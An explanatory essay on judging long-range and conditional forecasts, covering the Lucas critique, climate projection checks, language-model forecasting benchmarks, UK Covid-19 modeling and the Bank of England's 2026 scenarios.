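A finance ministry can check a forecast of next month's inflation within weeks. But its largest decisions depend on questions such as how a new tax would affect investment, or how hot the country will be in 2060. The ministry has to decide whether a forecaster's good record on short-term, checkable questions is a reason to trust the same forecaster on questions that are harder to check. Economists have argued about this for fifty years, and climate scientists have found a partial workaround.

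### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the large economic models of the time forecast well a few quarters ahead, but that this was no reason to trust them for evaluating new policies. Their equations described how people behaved under existing policies, and people behave differently when policies change. Simulating a new policy with those equations therefore gave a government no useful information about its effects.

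One of his examples was inflation and unemployment. Until the end of the 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern economists call the Phillips curve. Modelers built it into their equations, and their simulations implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

Lucas showed how this pattern could be real in the data and still useless for policy. A business sees the price of its own product before it knows what has happened to prices in general. When its price rises more than it expected, it can't tell whether customers want more of its product or whether all prices are going up. It assumes a bit of both and produces more. Output therefore rises only when inflation is higher than people expected. In simplified form:

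output above normal (%) = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose output rises 0.5% above normal for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expect. Inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%, and in a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. A modeler who fits a line to those years finds that output above normal equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. The line fits and forecasts well. The government then asks what would happen if inflation were 4% every year, and the model predicts that output would stay 1% above normal. But people would come to expect 4%, and output would return to normal, because 0.5 × (4 − 4) is zero. The model fails because the −1 in its equation depended on people expecting 2% inflation, and it becomes −2 once they expect 4%.

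Models with this fault could still forecast well because forecasters kept correcting them. Lucas noted that when an equation had missed in the same direction for several quarters, forecasters shifted its constant by the average miss. In the example, they would move the −1 gradually towards −2. This helps with next quarter's forecast, but not with a simulation of the next ten years, in which nobody makes the corrections.

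The errors can be large. An influential estimate of how a tax credit affects business investment assumed that firms expect the credit to last forever. If firms know that it usually lasts a year and returns only after about five, they will hurry to invest before it ends. Lucas calculated that the effect could then be about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he expected that treating investment delays more realistically would reduce that figure somewhat.

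A forecasting record can stay good even after the effects of policy have changed. Hendry simulated an economy in which a variable, say output, depends on its own previous value and on an outside influence. Partway through, he cut the share of output that carries over from one period to the next from 0.8 to 0.4, and raised a constant so that average output stayed at 100. A simple model fitted to the earlier period showed no sign of failing after the change. But suppose a government can permanently raise the outside influence by 1. Before the change, this would eventually raise output by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and after it by only 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7. The policy would have lost two-thirds of its effect without this showing in the forecast errors.

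The Phillips curve broke down in the 1970s. US inflation reached 12% in December 1974, and unemployment reached 9% the following month. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) recounts how Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent cited this breakdown as evidence against the modelers in 1979. They wrote that models of the late 1960s had predicted that 4% inflation would go with 4% unemployment, and that many economists had urged deliberate inflation on that basis.

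Defenders of the large models mostly accepted Lucas's logic but denied that it explained the 1970s. Franco Modigliani, who had helped build one of the models, said he had no objection in principle. Lawrence Klein ran a large model with a conventional change in government spending and got the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When he put in a jump in food or fuel prices, they rose together, as they had in reality. Otto Eckstein simulated six shocks with another model and found that the energy crisis had contributed most. Alan Blinder reported that the Phillips curve fitted again once modelers added oil prices, and that he found no sign of the shift in behavior that Lucas's explanation required.

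These replies are good evidence about what caused the inflation of the 1970s. They are a weaker defense of using the models for policy, because modelers added oil prices after the oil shock, and a model adjusted to fit the 1970s can still be wrong about permanent inflation. But the defenders were right that Lucas had shown only that behavior could shift, not by how much. As Stanley Fischer put it, somebody should have demonstrated the critique's practical importance rather than asserting it.

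Lucas's followers built models in which people's expectations are right on average. Hendry objects that Lucas's critique applies just as strongly to these models, because people's expectations are wrong after a sudden shock until they learn what has changed. He also argues that economists can test in advance whether an equation will still hold after a change of policy. One check is whether it held through earlier changes.

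Officials and many economists had trusted the Phillips curve, but it became contested after 1973. Blinder suspected that conservative ideology explained part of the success of Lucas's school. Even so, both sides made arguments that others could test against data.

The critique also applies to AI forecasters. A language model has learned from text about how people behaved under past policies, and it has no separate equation for expectations that an economist could inspect. A ministry can at least ask the model how people would adapt to a new policy, and test it on policy changes that happened after its training data ends. Lucas thought that forecasts of a policy's effects were feasible if the government followed a settled rule that people understood, because forecasters and the public would then expect the same thing. By this reasoning, a forecast of the effects of a permanent, announced tax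 rule deserves more trust than a forecast of the effects of a surprise tax.

### Past climate projections

Climate modelers are in a better position than economists because physics doesn't change when a government adopts a carbon tax. Human behavior affects the climate mainly through emissions, which modelers take as an assumption. So once enough years have passed, other scientists can check the emissions assumption and the physics separately.

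*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970, with the temperatures observed from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. Unlike a hindcast, this tests projections against data that the modelers could not have used for tuning.

They first compared projected and observed warming directly. Then they allowed for errors in the assumed emissions by using *forcing*, the extra energy in watts per square meter that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. For each projection and for the real world, they calculated how much warming went with a given increase in forcing from human activity, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts:

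warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected 1.0°C of warming from a 2.0-watt-per-square-metre increase in forcing, but forcing rose by only 1.4 watts and the world warmed by 0.7°C. The projection was much too hot, yet the model and the real world both warmed by 0.5°C per watt, equivalent to 1.85°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The model's physics was right, and the whole error came from the emissions it assumed.

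In the direct comparison, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. After the adjustment for forcing, 14 were. The best-known case is the model that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988 with three scenarios. Scenarios A and B projected more warming than occurred, but both were consistent with observations after the adjustment. Scenario C, which assumed drastic cuts in emissions, projected too little warming and was inconsistent with observations both before and after the adjustment. However, Hausfather and colleagues think the adjustment is unreliable when the assumed forcing is so far from what happened.

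The adjustment can also expose a projection that was right by luck. Several models from the early 1970s counted only carbon dioxide, so their forcing was low. They also assumed that the atmosphere responds instantly, ignoring the heat that the oceans absorb, so they projected too much warming for a given forcing. These errors roughly cancelled out, and the projected temperatures matched observations. One of these models, from 1970, passed the direct comparison but failed the adjusted one. Even a decades-long record can therefore mislead if nobody checks the method behind it.

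"Consistent" here means that the 95% range for the difference between projection and observation includes zero. This is a fairly lenient standard, and it is easier to meet over a short, noisy period, so Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis. They tested only global average temperature, so their results are not evidence that a model can project rainfall in a particular region.

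Later data have mostly supported the models. RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, updated its comparisons in January 2026 and found observed temperatures slightly below Hansen's Scenario B. The scenario's forcing differed significantly from what happened, so this isn't a clean test of the physics. RealClimate also found that the long-term trends in the generation of models from about 2011 fit observations well. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that the next generation warms about 25% faster than observed on average because some of its models run hot. But *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) describes a new grading method that suggests the hot models were the accurate ones.

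Climate projections are heavily politicized, since accepting them implies costly cuts in the use of fossil fuels. With a direct comparison alone, an opponent of the 1988 model can point to Scenario A and a supporter to Scenario B. After the adjustment, both scenarios get the same result, so each side has less room to choose the one that suits it.

An institution can ask any long-range forecaster, including an AI system, for the assumptions behind a forecast. If an AI system gives a water agency a 30% chance of a shortage in 2040 and no other figures, nobody will be able to tell later which part of its reasoning failed. The agency should also ask for the population, rainfall and water use that the system expects, and for its forecast under two or three other values of each. Officials can then compare the expected figures with the actual ones long before 2040.

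### Long horizons and broken trends

AI forecasters don't have decades-old forecasts to check, so researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute test them on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations grow, trade and fight. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, gave language models a report on a game at turn 60, asked about later turns, and scored the answers against how the game continued. They report results for nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the leaders. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for questions 210 turns ahead. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at the longer range.

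Better models don't necessarily solve this. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested nearly 30 language models on forecasts given as ranges rather than single probabilities. For example, a model had to estimate the number of measles cases that the actual count had a 90% chance of staying below. The data were weekly US case counts from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. More capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64 between general capability and accuracy) but less accurate twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

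Measles cases rise faster and faster, then collapse. The more capable models detected the rise and extended it, which raised the top of their ranges. This helped in the worst seasons but caused large errors in ordinary ones. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern for early COVID-19 cases, the US housing bubble and hyperinflation. When they gave the models artificial data that grew in a straight line before a crash, the more capable models again did better. The problem is therefore accelerating growth that ends. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

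Yes/no questions can hide how large an error is. If the question is only whether prices will double, an estimate millions of times too high can score as well as one slightly too high. In the Freeciv tests, more capable models did better on yes/no questions and worse on ranges. An agency that needs to know how bad an epidemic could get should therefore test a system on ranges, which most public benchmarks don't do.

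The models in these tests mostly received only numbers, could not search for news and used little reasoning, so a full forecasting system might do better. Telling them which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting made the more capable models more accurate again, though they may have recalled how the pandemic went. For hyperinflation, telling the models what the data described made no difference, though they could identify the crisis when asked.

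Forecasts of AI progress have had the opposite fault of being too low. When AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, a forecast made that summer, which gave this a 5% chance, earned a Brier score of 0.95² ≈ 0.90, close to the worst possible. AI systems drew level with superforecasters on ForecastBench that same summer, so a good record on elections and share prices did not carry over to forecasts about AI. Alexander reports that some experts doubt that AI is especially hard to forecast, despite underestimates every year.

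A likely reason is that forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in the 26 years since the prizes began, or about 4% a year, close to the 5% forecast. But that rate came from years when only humans could solve such problems. Like the Phillips curve, it depended on conditions that had since changed.

AI forecasters overestimated growth in epidemics and underestimated it in AI, so an agency can't correct long-range forecasts by adjusting them all in the same direction. It needs a separate record for each subject, and it should ask what is driving a trend and what could stop it.

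### Consistency checks

Even when no outcome is available, an agency can check whether a system's forecasts contradict one another. Suppose that a ministry asks an AI system four questions in separate sessions. The system gives a 20% chance of a naval blockade next year. It gives a 70% chance of a recession if there is a blockade, and 10% if there isn't. Asked about a recession without any condition, it says 35%. But that figure should be the average of 70% and 10%, weighted by the chance of a blockade:

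0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22

The ministry knows a year before the outcome that at least one of the four answers must be wrong, and it can narrow down where the error is. Even if a blockade made a recession certain, the overall chance of a recession would be only 28%, so changing the 70% figure alone can't bring it to 35%. To reach 35% by changing one other number, the chance of a blockade would have to be about 42%, or the chance of a recession without one about 26%.

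In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated such tests using ten rules from probability theory. To compare violations of different rules, they measured *arbitrage*, the guaranteed profit a bettor could make against the forecaster.

Imagine that the AI system has to accept bets at its own probabilities. A bettor sells it a ticket for 35 cents that pays $1 if there is a recession. To cover that dollar, the bettor buys three things from the system:

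- a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 in a recession, with a refund if there is no blockade;
- a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 in a recession, with a refund if there is a blockade;
- insurance for 12 cents that pays 60 cents if there is a blockade.

These cost 92 cents. If there is a blockade, the bettor gets back 10 cents from the refund and 60 from the insurance. If there isn't, the refund is 70 cents. Either way, the cover costs a net 22 cents and the bettor keeps 13 cents.

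Paleka and colleagues' measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. If a system gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, it scores 0.01, which is their threshold for failure. If it gives 89% and 1%, the total is also off by ten points, but the score is about 0.057. The blockade forecasts score about 0.021, roughly twice the threshold.

To find out whether consistency is a sign of accuracy, the researchers tested eight language models with various prompts. They took some questions from forecasting platforms and generated others from news articles. All the questions had resolved by September 2024. The table shows how strongly violations of six of the rules correlated with worse Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together perfectly.

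| What should hold | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Chance of both events fits the chance of each | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Overall chance is the weighted average (the blockade check) | 0.20 | −0.11 |

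The correlation of 0.92 is impressive but probably overstates the link between consistency and accuracy. It is the highest of 40 that the researchers calculated, using two measures of inconsistency and two sets of questions. They tested few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Still, error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with Brier scores on the same two sets, so checking the rule for conditional probabilities seems to measure something more than general ability. The rule in the blockade example was a poor guide to accuracy on most measures. Following that rule is therefore little reason to trust a set of forecasts, although breaking it proves that they contain an error.

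Making a system more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A system that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a language model related questions and then adjusts the answers until a bettor can't profit from them. In the blockade example, this would change both the 35% and the 22% to about 28%, which removes the contradiction without adding any information about blockades or recessions. In their experiments, the adjusted forecasts broke the targeted consistency rules less often, but they did not reliably do better on other rules or become more accurate.

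An agency should therefore not tell vendors in advance which consistency rules it will check, because they could train their systems to pass. It should also ask the related questions in separate sessions, because a system given all four at once can adjust its answers to be consistent. Such checks are also available for distant questions, and Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 of them about events up to 2028.

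### Conditional and causal forecasts

The ministry still couldn't work out the effect of a blockade from four consistent answers. Recession is 60 percentage points more likely with a blockade than without one, but part of that gap may exist because blockades tend to happen when the economy is already in trouble. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a trade war, which would make both a blockade and a recession more likely. The table divides 100 possible futures on that assumption.

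| | Recession with a blockade | Recession without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade war (25 futures) | 80% of 15 | 45% of 10 | 35 points |
| No trade war (75 futures) | 40% of 5 | 5% of 70 | 35 points |
| All 100 futures | 70% of 20 | 10% of 80 | 60 points |

The conditional forecasts of a recession, 70% with a blockade and 10% without one, are both correct here. But if the trade war is the only common cause of the blockade and the recession, a blockade adds only 35 points to the chance of a recession. A ministry that took the 60-point difference between the forecasts as the effect of a blockade would overestimate what it could gain by preventing a blockade.

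Experts Alexander consulted suggest that AI systems could produce causal forecasts in this way, by splitting the future according to many such variables. Ten yes/no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. The method works only if the list includes everything important that affects both the blockade and the economy. It also goes wrong if the list includes things the blockade would change, such as shipping costs, because holding them fixed removes part of the effect. At least one company, FutureSearch, does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch tells customers to use a different tool when the condition is something they control, such as how much to fund a project. That distinction is correct, but it isn't evidence that the tool estimates effects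 accurately.

AI systems had trouble with even plain conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test. Alexander's impression is that the systems didn't entirely understand the concept. The researchers he spoke to expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

Lee and colleagues test causal forecasts by replaying saved games of Freeciv with one change, either switching a civilization's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold. Telling the models about the change improved the average forecast of all nine, but only slightly (by 0.013 to 0.062). They also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score hardly moved (0.165 against 0.169). With the republic condition, its score rose to 0.360, which means larger errors. The model was therefore reacting to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". Lee and colleagues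 call the two kinds of change demonstrations, and two are too few to support firm conclusions.

In a larger test, published in October 2026 as *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues used 475 Freeciv worlds, eleven language models and eleven kinds of change, such as adding cities or altering how civilizations feel about each other. For each change they also ran an unaltered copy of the game and a placebo, a change with little or no effect.

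Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but predicted its size poorly. Li and colleagues' score for size is 1 minus the total error divided by the total true effect. If a change adds two cities and the model predicts five, the error is three and the score is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. Predicting no effect scores 0. In the standard worlds, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, so they were less accurate than a forecast that every change would do nothing. The main reason was that the models overreacted, shifting their forecasts as much for placebos as for real changes.

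Models that made good ordinary forecasts did not consistently forecast effects well. This is the most direct evidence so far that an agency can't infer one skill from the other, although it comes from a game, and newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, it scored +0.13. Randomness in the game limits even a perfectly informed forecaster to about 0.39. Knowing how the world works helped, as it does in climate modeling. A ministry might get better causal forecasts by giving an AI system a well-tested economic model than by asking for its unaided judgment.

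Asking the system to draw a graph of causes and effects is less promising. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents real questions that had already resolved and let them search only articles from before a set date. Agents that only searched chose the right answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for those that also had to build a graph. The graphs contained only about a tenth of the events that later proved most important, although correct forecasts came with somewhat better graphs. Officials may find such a graph useful for spotting a missing cause, but they shouldn't trust a forecast more because it comes with one.

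Outside games, a ministry can test causal forecasts when it introduces a policy in some towns before others. If it picks the early towns at random, the later difference between them and the other towns measures the policy's effect, and the ministry can ask an AI system to predict that difference before the results come in. Lucas's tax credit is still a reason for caution, because firms that know a pilot will end after a year may respond quite differently from firms that expect the policy to last.

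## Choosing between a forecast and a set of scenarios

A forecast estimates how many people an epidemic will kill, while a projection estimates how many it would kill under a given assumption, such as schools staying open. Both produce a number of deaths, and British ministers often confused the two during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, describes them as answers to "what will" and "what if" questions. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that people had often taken scenarios as predictions, although scientists had not presented them that way.

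### Imperial College's Report 9

On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on the new coronavirus, known as Report 9. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government in a crisis, considered slides from it the same day.

*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) adapted a simulation from earlier work on pandemic flu. Each simulated person had a home and, where applicable, a school or workplace, and the virus spread through contacts in those places and in the wider community. Most of the assumptions about the virus came from a few weeks of data. The epidemic's early growth in Wuhan suggested an R0 of 2.4. A sample of Chinese cases, adjusted for the ages of people in Britain, suggested the virus would kill 0.9% of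 those it infected, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%.

The team first calculated what would happen if the government did nothing and nobody changed their behavior. About 81% of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die, not counting any extra deaths because hospitals were full. Anyone with a calculator can roughly reproduce this figure. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so the number of deaths would be

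65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000.

Rounding could account for most of the gap, because a fatality rate just under 0.95% also rounds to 0.9% and would give about 500,000 deaths. Even the 81% doesn't depend much on the simulation. In the simplest epidemic model, where everyone mixes evenly, the share z who eventually catch the disease solves z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z), which gives 88% when R0 is 2.4. The simulated share is lower, probably because people mostly meet the same relatives and colleagues. The estimate of half a million deaths therefore followed from a few assumptions about the virus and hardly depended on the details of Imperial's computer code, which critics later attacked.

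The most important of these assumptions was the fatality rate. When the team varied R0 from 2.0 to 2.6, deaths ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. Putting the lowest and highest fatality rates into the formula above gives about 210,000 and 740,000 deaths.

The team then compared doing nothing with two strategies. *Mitigation* would slow the epidemic without stopping it. *Suppression* would push the number of people each case infects below one, so that the epidemic would shrink. In the suppression scenarios, the government would switch social distancing on whenever new intensive-care cases passed a weekly threshold, and off again when they fell to a quarter of that threshold. The table gives results for an R0 of 2.4, and the ranges come from varying the threshold.

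| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak need for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behavior | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, and keep over-70s apart from others for a few months | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine households, and distance everyone when needed | 85,000–98,000 over two years | About twice capacity |
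| Suppression, also closing schools and universities when needed | 8,700–39,000 over two years | Within capacity |

The comparison between policies was the most useful part of Report 9 for a government choosing a policy, and it was more reliable than any single figure. Ferguson and colleagues found that changing R0 or the fatality rate within a broad range made little difference to how the policies compared. Even if they had overestimated the need for intensive care fourfold, mitigation would still have required twice the beds that Britain had.

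However, the team also concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, although they had not considered its economic or ethical implications. Their projections couldn't establish this without a judgment that avoiding overwhelmed hospitals justified long restrictions, and that judgment was for ministers to make.

Critics later treated the 510,000 as a failed prediction. In a *Parliamentary Debate*, one speaker called it "the 500,000 dead prediction" and blamed it for panicking the government. This was unfair, because the team had described the absence of any measures or change in behavior as "unlikely". But they had also written that they "would predict" 510,000 deaths in an unmitigated epidemic, which made the figure easy to mistake for a forecast. The lockdown that began on March 23 then removed the condition that estimate depended on, so the lower death toll could not show that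 the figure was wrong.

Imperial College London's earlier *NPIs summary* (2020), dated March 2, now carries a clear warning that its results describe a reasonable worst case, not the most likely outcome. But the warning is labeled "added for publication", so the officials who first received the paper may not have seen it.

The government largely trusted Imperial's advice in March 2020. Scientists contested its assumptions, as they should with a new virus. The advice also became politicized, because people defending the lockdown and people attacking it both found the 510,000 figure useful.

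### What the Covid Inquiry concluded

The Inquiry found that many of the problems with modeling began with officials' requests. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that officials asked questions too detailed for the available evidence. They overwhelmed SPI-M-O, the government's committee of epidemic modelers, with requests to model very specific policies. Other scientific committees received requests too vague to answer and lost time finding out what officials wanted.

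The government also failed to tell modelers what it was trying to achieve or which policies it would never consider. John Edmunds, a member of the committee, told the Inquiry that the modelers had been slow to examine lockdowns in early March 2020 because they weren't sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. As a result, ministers had little analysis of lockdowns before they imposed one.

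In September 2020, a briefing for Britain's finance minister described a short "circuit breaker" lockdown as catastrophic for the economy. It didn't analyse what would happen without one, when more people would be ill or afraid to go out. The minister therefore couldn't tell how much of the damage would come from the lockdown itself.

That autumn, ministers publicly justified a second lockdown partly with draft worst-case scenarios. When events did not match the scenarios, journalists and politicians criticized the modelers for failed predictions. The modelers had made no predictions and were being blamed for how ministers had used their work.

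The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's best-known finding is that the government should have imposed the first lockdown a week earlier. According to its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modeling showed that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1, 2020. The Inquiry rejected the criticism that the lockdown was wrong, but thought earlier voluntary restrictions might have made it shorter or unnecessary.

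The 23,000 came from work by Ferguson and others at Imperial, who had estimated that acting a week earlier would have cut deaths by 48%, from about 48,000 to 25,000. This too is a projection, about a past that didn't happen. Yet the Inquiry stated in its summary that modeling had "established" the figure. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that this wording was too certain. It had also learned from Ferguson that the modelers had assumed both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 started a week earlier.

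The second objection is more serious. The summary credited the compulsory lockdown alone with a benefit that the modelers had calculated for both sets of measures together. The figure therefore can't be used to determine what an earlier lockdown would have achieved by itself, or whether earlier voluntary measures would have been enough, a possibility the Inquiry itself had raised.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive. He noted that the full report used more careful words and that the original paper hadn't made clear that the voluntary measures moved too. But he stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence rather than one model. That is reasonable, because the case for acting earlier in a growing epidemic doesn't depend on the exact number. Still, the Inquiry overstated a scenario in its own summary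 after criticizing ministers for misreading scenarios.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used another model and estimated a larger effect, with about 34,000 fewer deaths in England by June 1 if lockdown had begun a week earlier. Such estimates are very sensitive to how fast the epidemic was growing. A week earlier, there are half as many infections if they double every seven days, but only a quarter as many if they double every three and a half days.

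Others rejected the finding altogether. A commentator for UnHerd (2025) accused the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modeling as fact. Heneghan was not a neutral critic, since he was one of the dissenting scientists Prime Minister Boris Johnson consulted before the second lockdown. But the regulator, which took no position on lockdowns, made much the same complaint about the wording.

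### The Omicron scenarios of December 2021

Modelers faced a similar problem when the Omicron variant reached Britain in late 2021. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) notes that infections were doubling about every two days, but that the variant's effect on hospitals was "yet to be seen". England already had restrictions called Plan B, and the government had to decide before Christmas whether to add more.

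By then, a Covid-19 taskforce at the center of government was responsible for commissioning the scientific advice. Two university groups, at Warwick and at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, produced the scenarios. *Warwick Omicron Modelling* (Dyson and Keeling, 2021), for example, compared continuing with Plan B with returning to all or half of the restrictions of the previous spring. New restrictions could start on either of two dates and end on any of three, giving up to twelve alternatives to Plan B.

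A summary of the modelers' results, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has released, gave these ranges if England kept to Plan B:

- 600,000 to 2 million infections a day at the peak;
- 3,000 to 10,000 hospital admissions a day;
- 600 to 6,000 deaths a day.

The government kept to Plan B, as the scenario assumed. Admissions in England peaked at roughly 2,000 a day around the new year, and deaths stayed below 300 a day. Both were below the range. Unlike with Report 9, a change of policy can't explain the difference.

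The modelers' short-term forecast did much better. In mid-December, SPI-M-O (2021) considered it highly likely that England would have 1,000 to 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year, and the actual number was near the top of that range. Many of those patients had already caught the virus by then, so the forecast depended less on unknown features of Omicron.

The main complaint was that the scenarios left out the possibility that Omicron was mild, which early reports from South Africa suggested it might be. On December 18, Fraser Nelson, then editor of the *Spectator*, raised this on Twitter with Graham Medley, the modeling committee's co-chair. Medley replied that modelers generally modeled what officials asked them to, and that decision-makers were mostly interested in situations where they had to decide something. If Omicron was mild, no new restrictions would be needed.

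Medley's answer makes sense for a planner deciding how many beds to prepare for a bad winter. It is a poor basis for deciding on restrictions, because ministers also needed to know how likely it was that they could safely do nothing. Leaving out the mild scenarios made 3,000 to 10,000 look like the full range of possible outcomes.

The modelers also replied to critics who thought they had assumed that Omicron was as dangerous as Delta, the previous variant. In *Omicron scenarios*, Barnard, Davies and colleagues (2021) explained on December 22 that they had assumed equal severity only for people with no immunity. Omicron mostly infected people who had some protection from vaccines or earlier infections, so the average case in their scenarios was milder than with Delta. They also included scenarios in which Omicron was 70% as severe as Delta in people without immunity.

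This corrected a misunderstanding, but it still didn't tell ministers how likely a much milder Omicron was. Severity mattered because a variant 80% milder than Delta puts a quarter as many people in hospital as one 20% milder. Officials could have adjusted the results themselves. Other things being equal, halving the assumed severity reduces 3,000 admissions a day to 1,500, and the actual peak was between those two figures.

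The modelers did warn about uncertainty. December advice released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) gave a peak of "at least" 3,000 admissions a day, mentioned much worse scenarios and noted "many uncertainties". But "at least" presented the lowest of the chosen scenarios as a minimum, which made it a forecast. The Omicron advice was contested for good scientific reasons, but it was also politicized, because people on both sides judged it by whether they wanted more restrictions.

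### The Bank of England's scenarios

The Bank of England had the opposite problem, since it relied heavily on a single central forecast. It published the forecast with a fan chart, whose colored bands show the probability of different inflation rates and widen further into the future. In the 2024 review, Bernanke advised the Bank to drop fan charts, which he thought had weak foundations and gave the public little information. He also advised giving the central forecast less prominence and publishing scenarios alongside it.

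Bernanke wanted scenarios for specific purposes. The Bank could use them to compare the effects of different interest rates, to show what a jump in oil prices would do, or to show how badly a policy would turn out if the Bank had misunderstood the economy. Staff could also use scenarios to explain past errors, as they later did for the inflation surge.

In April 2026 the Bank went further and used three scenarios instead of a central forecast. A war in the Middle East had raised the price of oil from $64 a barrel to about $100, and nobody knew how long the disruption would last. The table summarizes the scenarios in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). "Knock-on effects" are further rises in wages and prices as workers and firms react to higher inflation.

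| | Energy prices | Knock-on effects | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | Follow the futures markets | None | A little over 3.5% | A little below 2% |
| Scenario B | Similar peak, but stay higher for longer | Modest | A little over 3.5% | Close to 2% |
| Scenario C | Rise sharply and stay high | Much stronger | Over 6% | About 2.5% |

The scenarios helped explain the Bank's committee's decision, by eight votes to one, to keep its interest rate at 3.75%. Readers could see that something like Scenario C would call for a higher rate, and that they should watch for energy prices that stayed high and wages that started to rise in response.

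But the Bank didn't publish a probability for any of the scenarios. If inflation peaks at 3.6% in Scenarios A and B and at 6.1% in C, a reader who gives C a 10% chance expects an average peak of about 3.9%, and one who gives it a 40% chance expects 4.6%. Those two readers would probably want different interest rates, and they couldn't tell from the scenarios whose estimate was closer to the committee's view.

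A second weakness is that the scenarios change several things at once. Scenario B differs from A in energy prices, knock-on effects and how much households save, so comparing their inflation rates doesn't show which of these matters most. All three scenarios assume the same path for interest rates, so they can't be used to compare policies. The Bank compared them separately, using simple rules for setting rates, but acknowledged that those calculations assume everyone knows which scenario is coming.

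Scenarios also make it harder to hold a forecaster to account, because inflation will probably end up near one of the three. The Bank limited this problem by continuing to publish a short-term forecast. Outsiders could still identify an error when June inflation came in at 2.6%, 0.4 percentage points below what staff had expected in April.

The July edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again includes a central projection, which it calls "a reasonable baseline" and sets beside a milder and an adverse scenario. This let the committee tell readers that inflation was more likely to exceed the baseline than to fall short of it, a statement that would have meant little with three scenarios and no central projection. The vote to keep rates unchanged was closer this time, at six to three. The Bank cautioned that its projections did not show the full distribution of risks,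 so readers still couldn't tell how likely the committee thought the adverse scenario was.

This is closer to what Bernanke recommended, and it is better than either a forecast or a set of scenarios alone. Adding rough probabilities would improve it further. Committee members might disagree about them, but the Bank already publishes their disagreements about interest rates. So far, the dispute over the Bank's methods and advice has been more technical than political.

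### A high-emission scenario as "business as usual"

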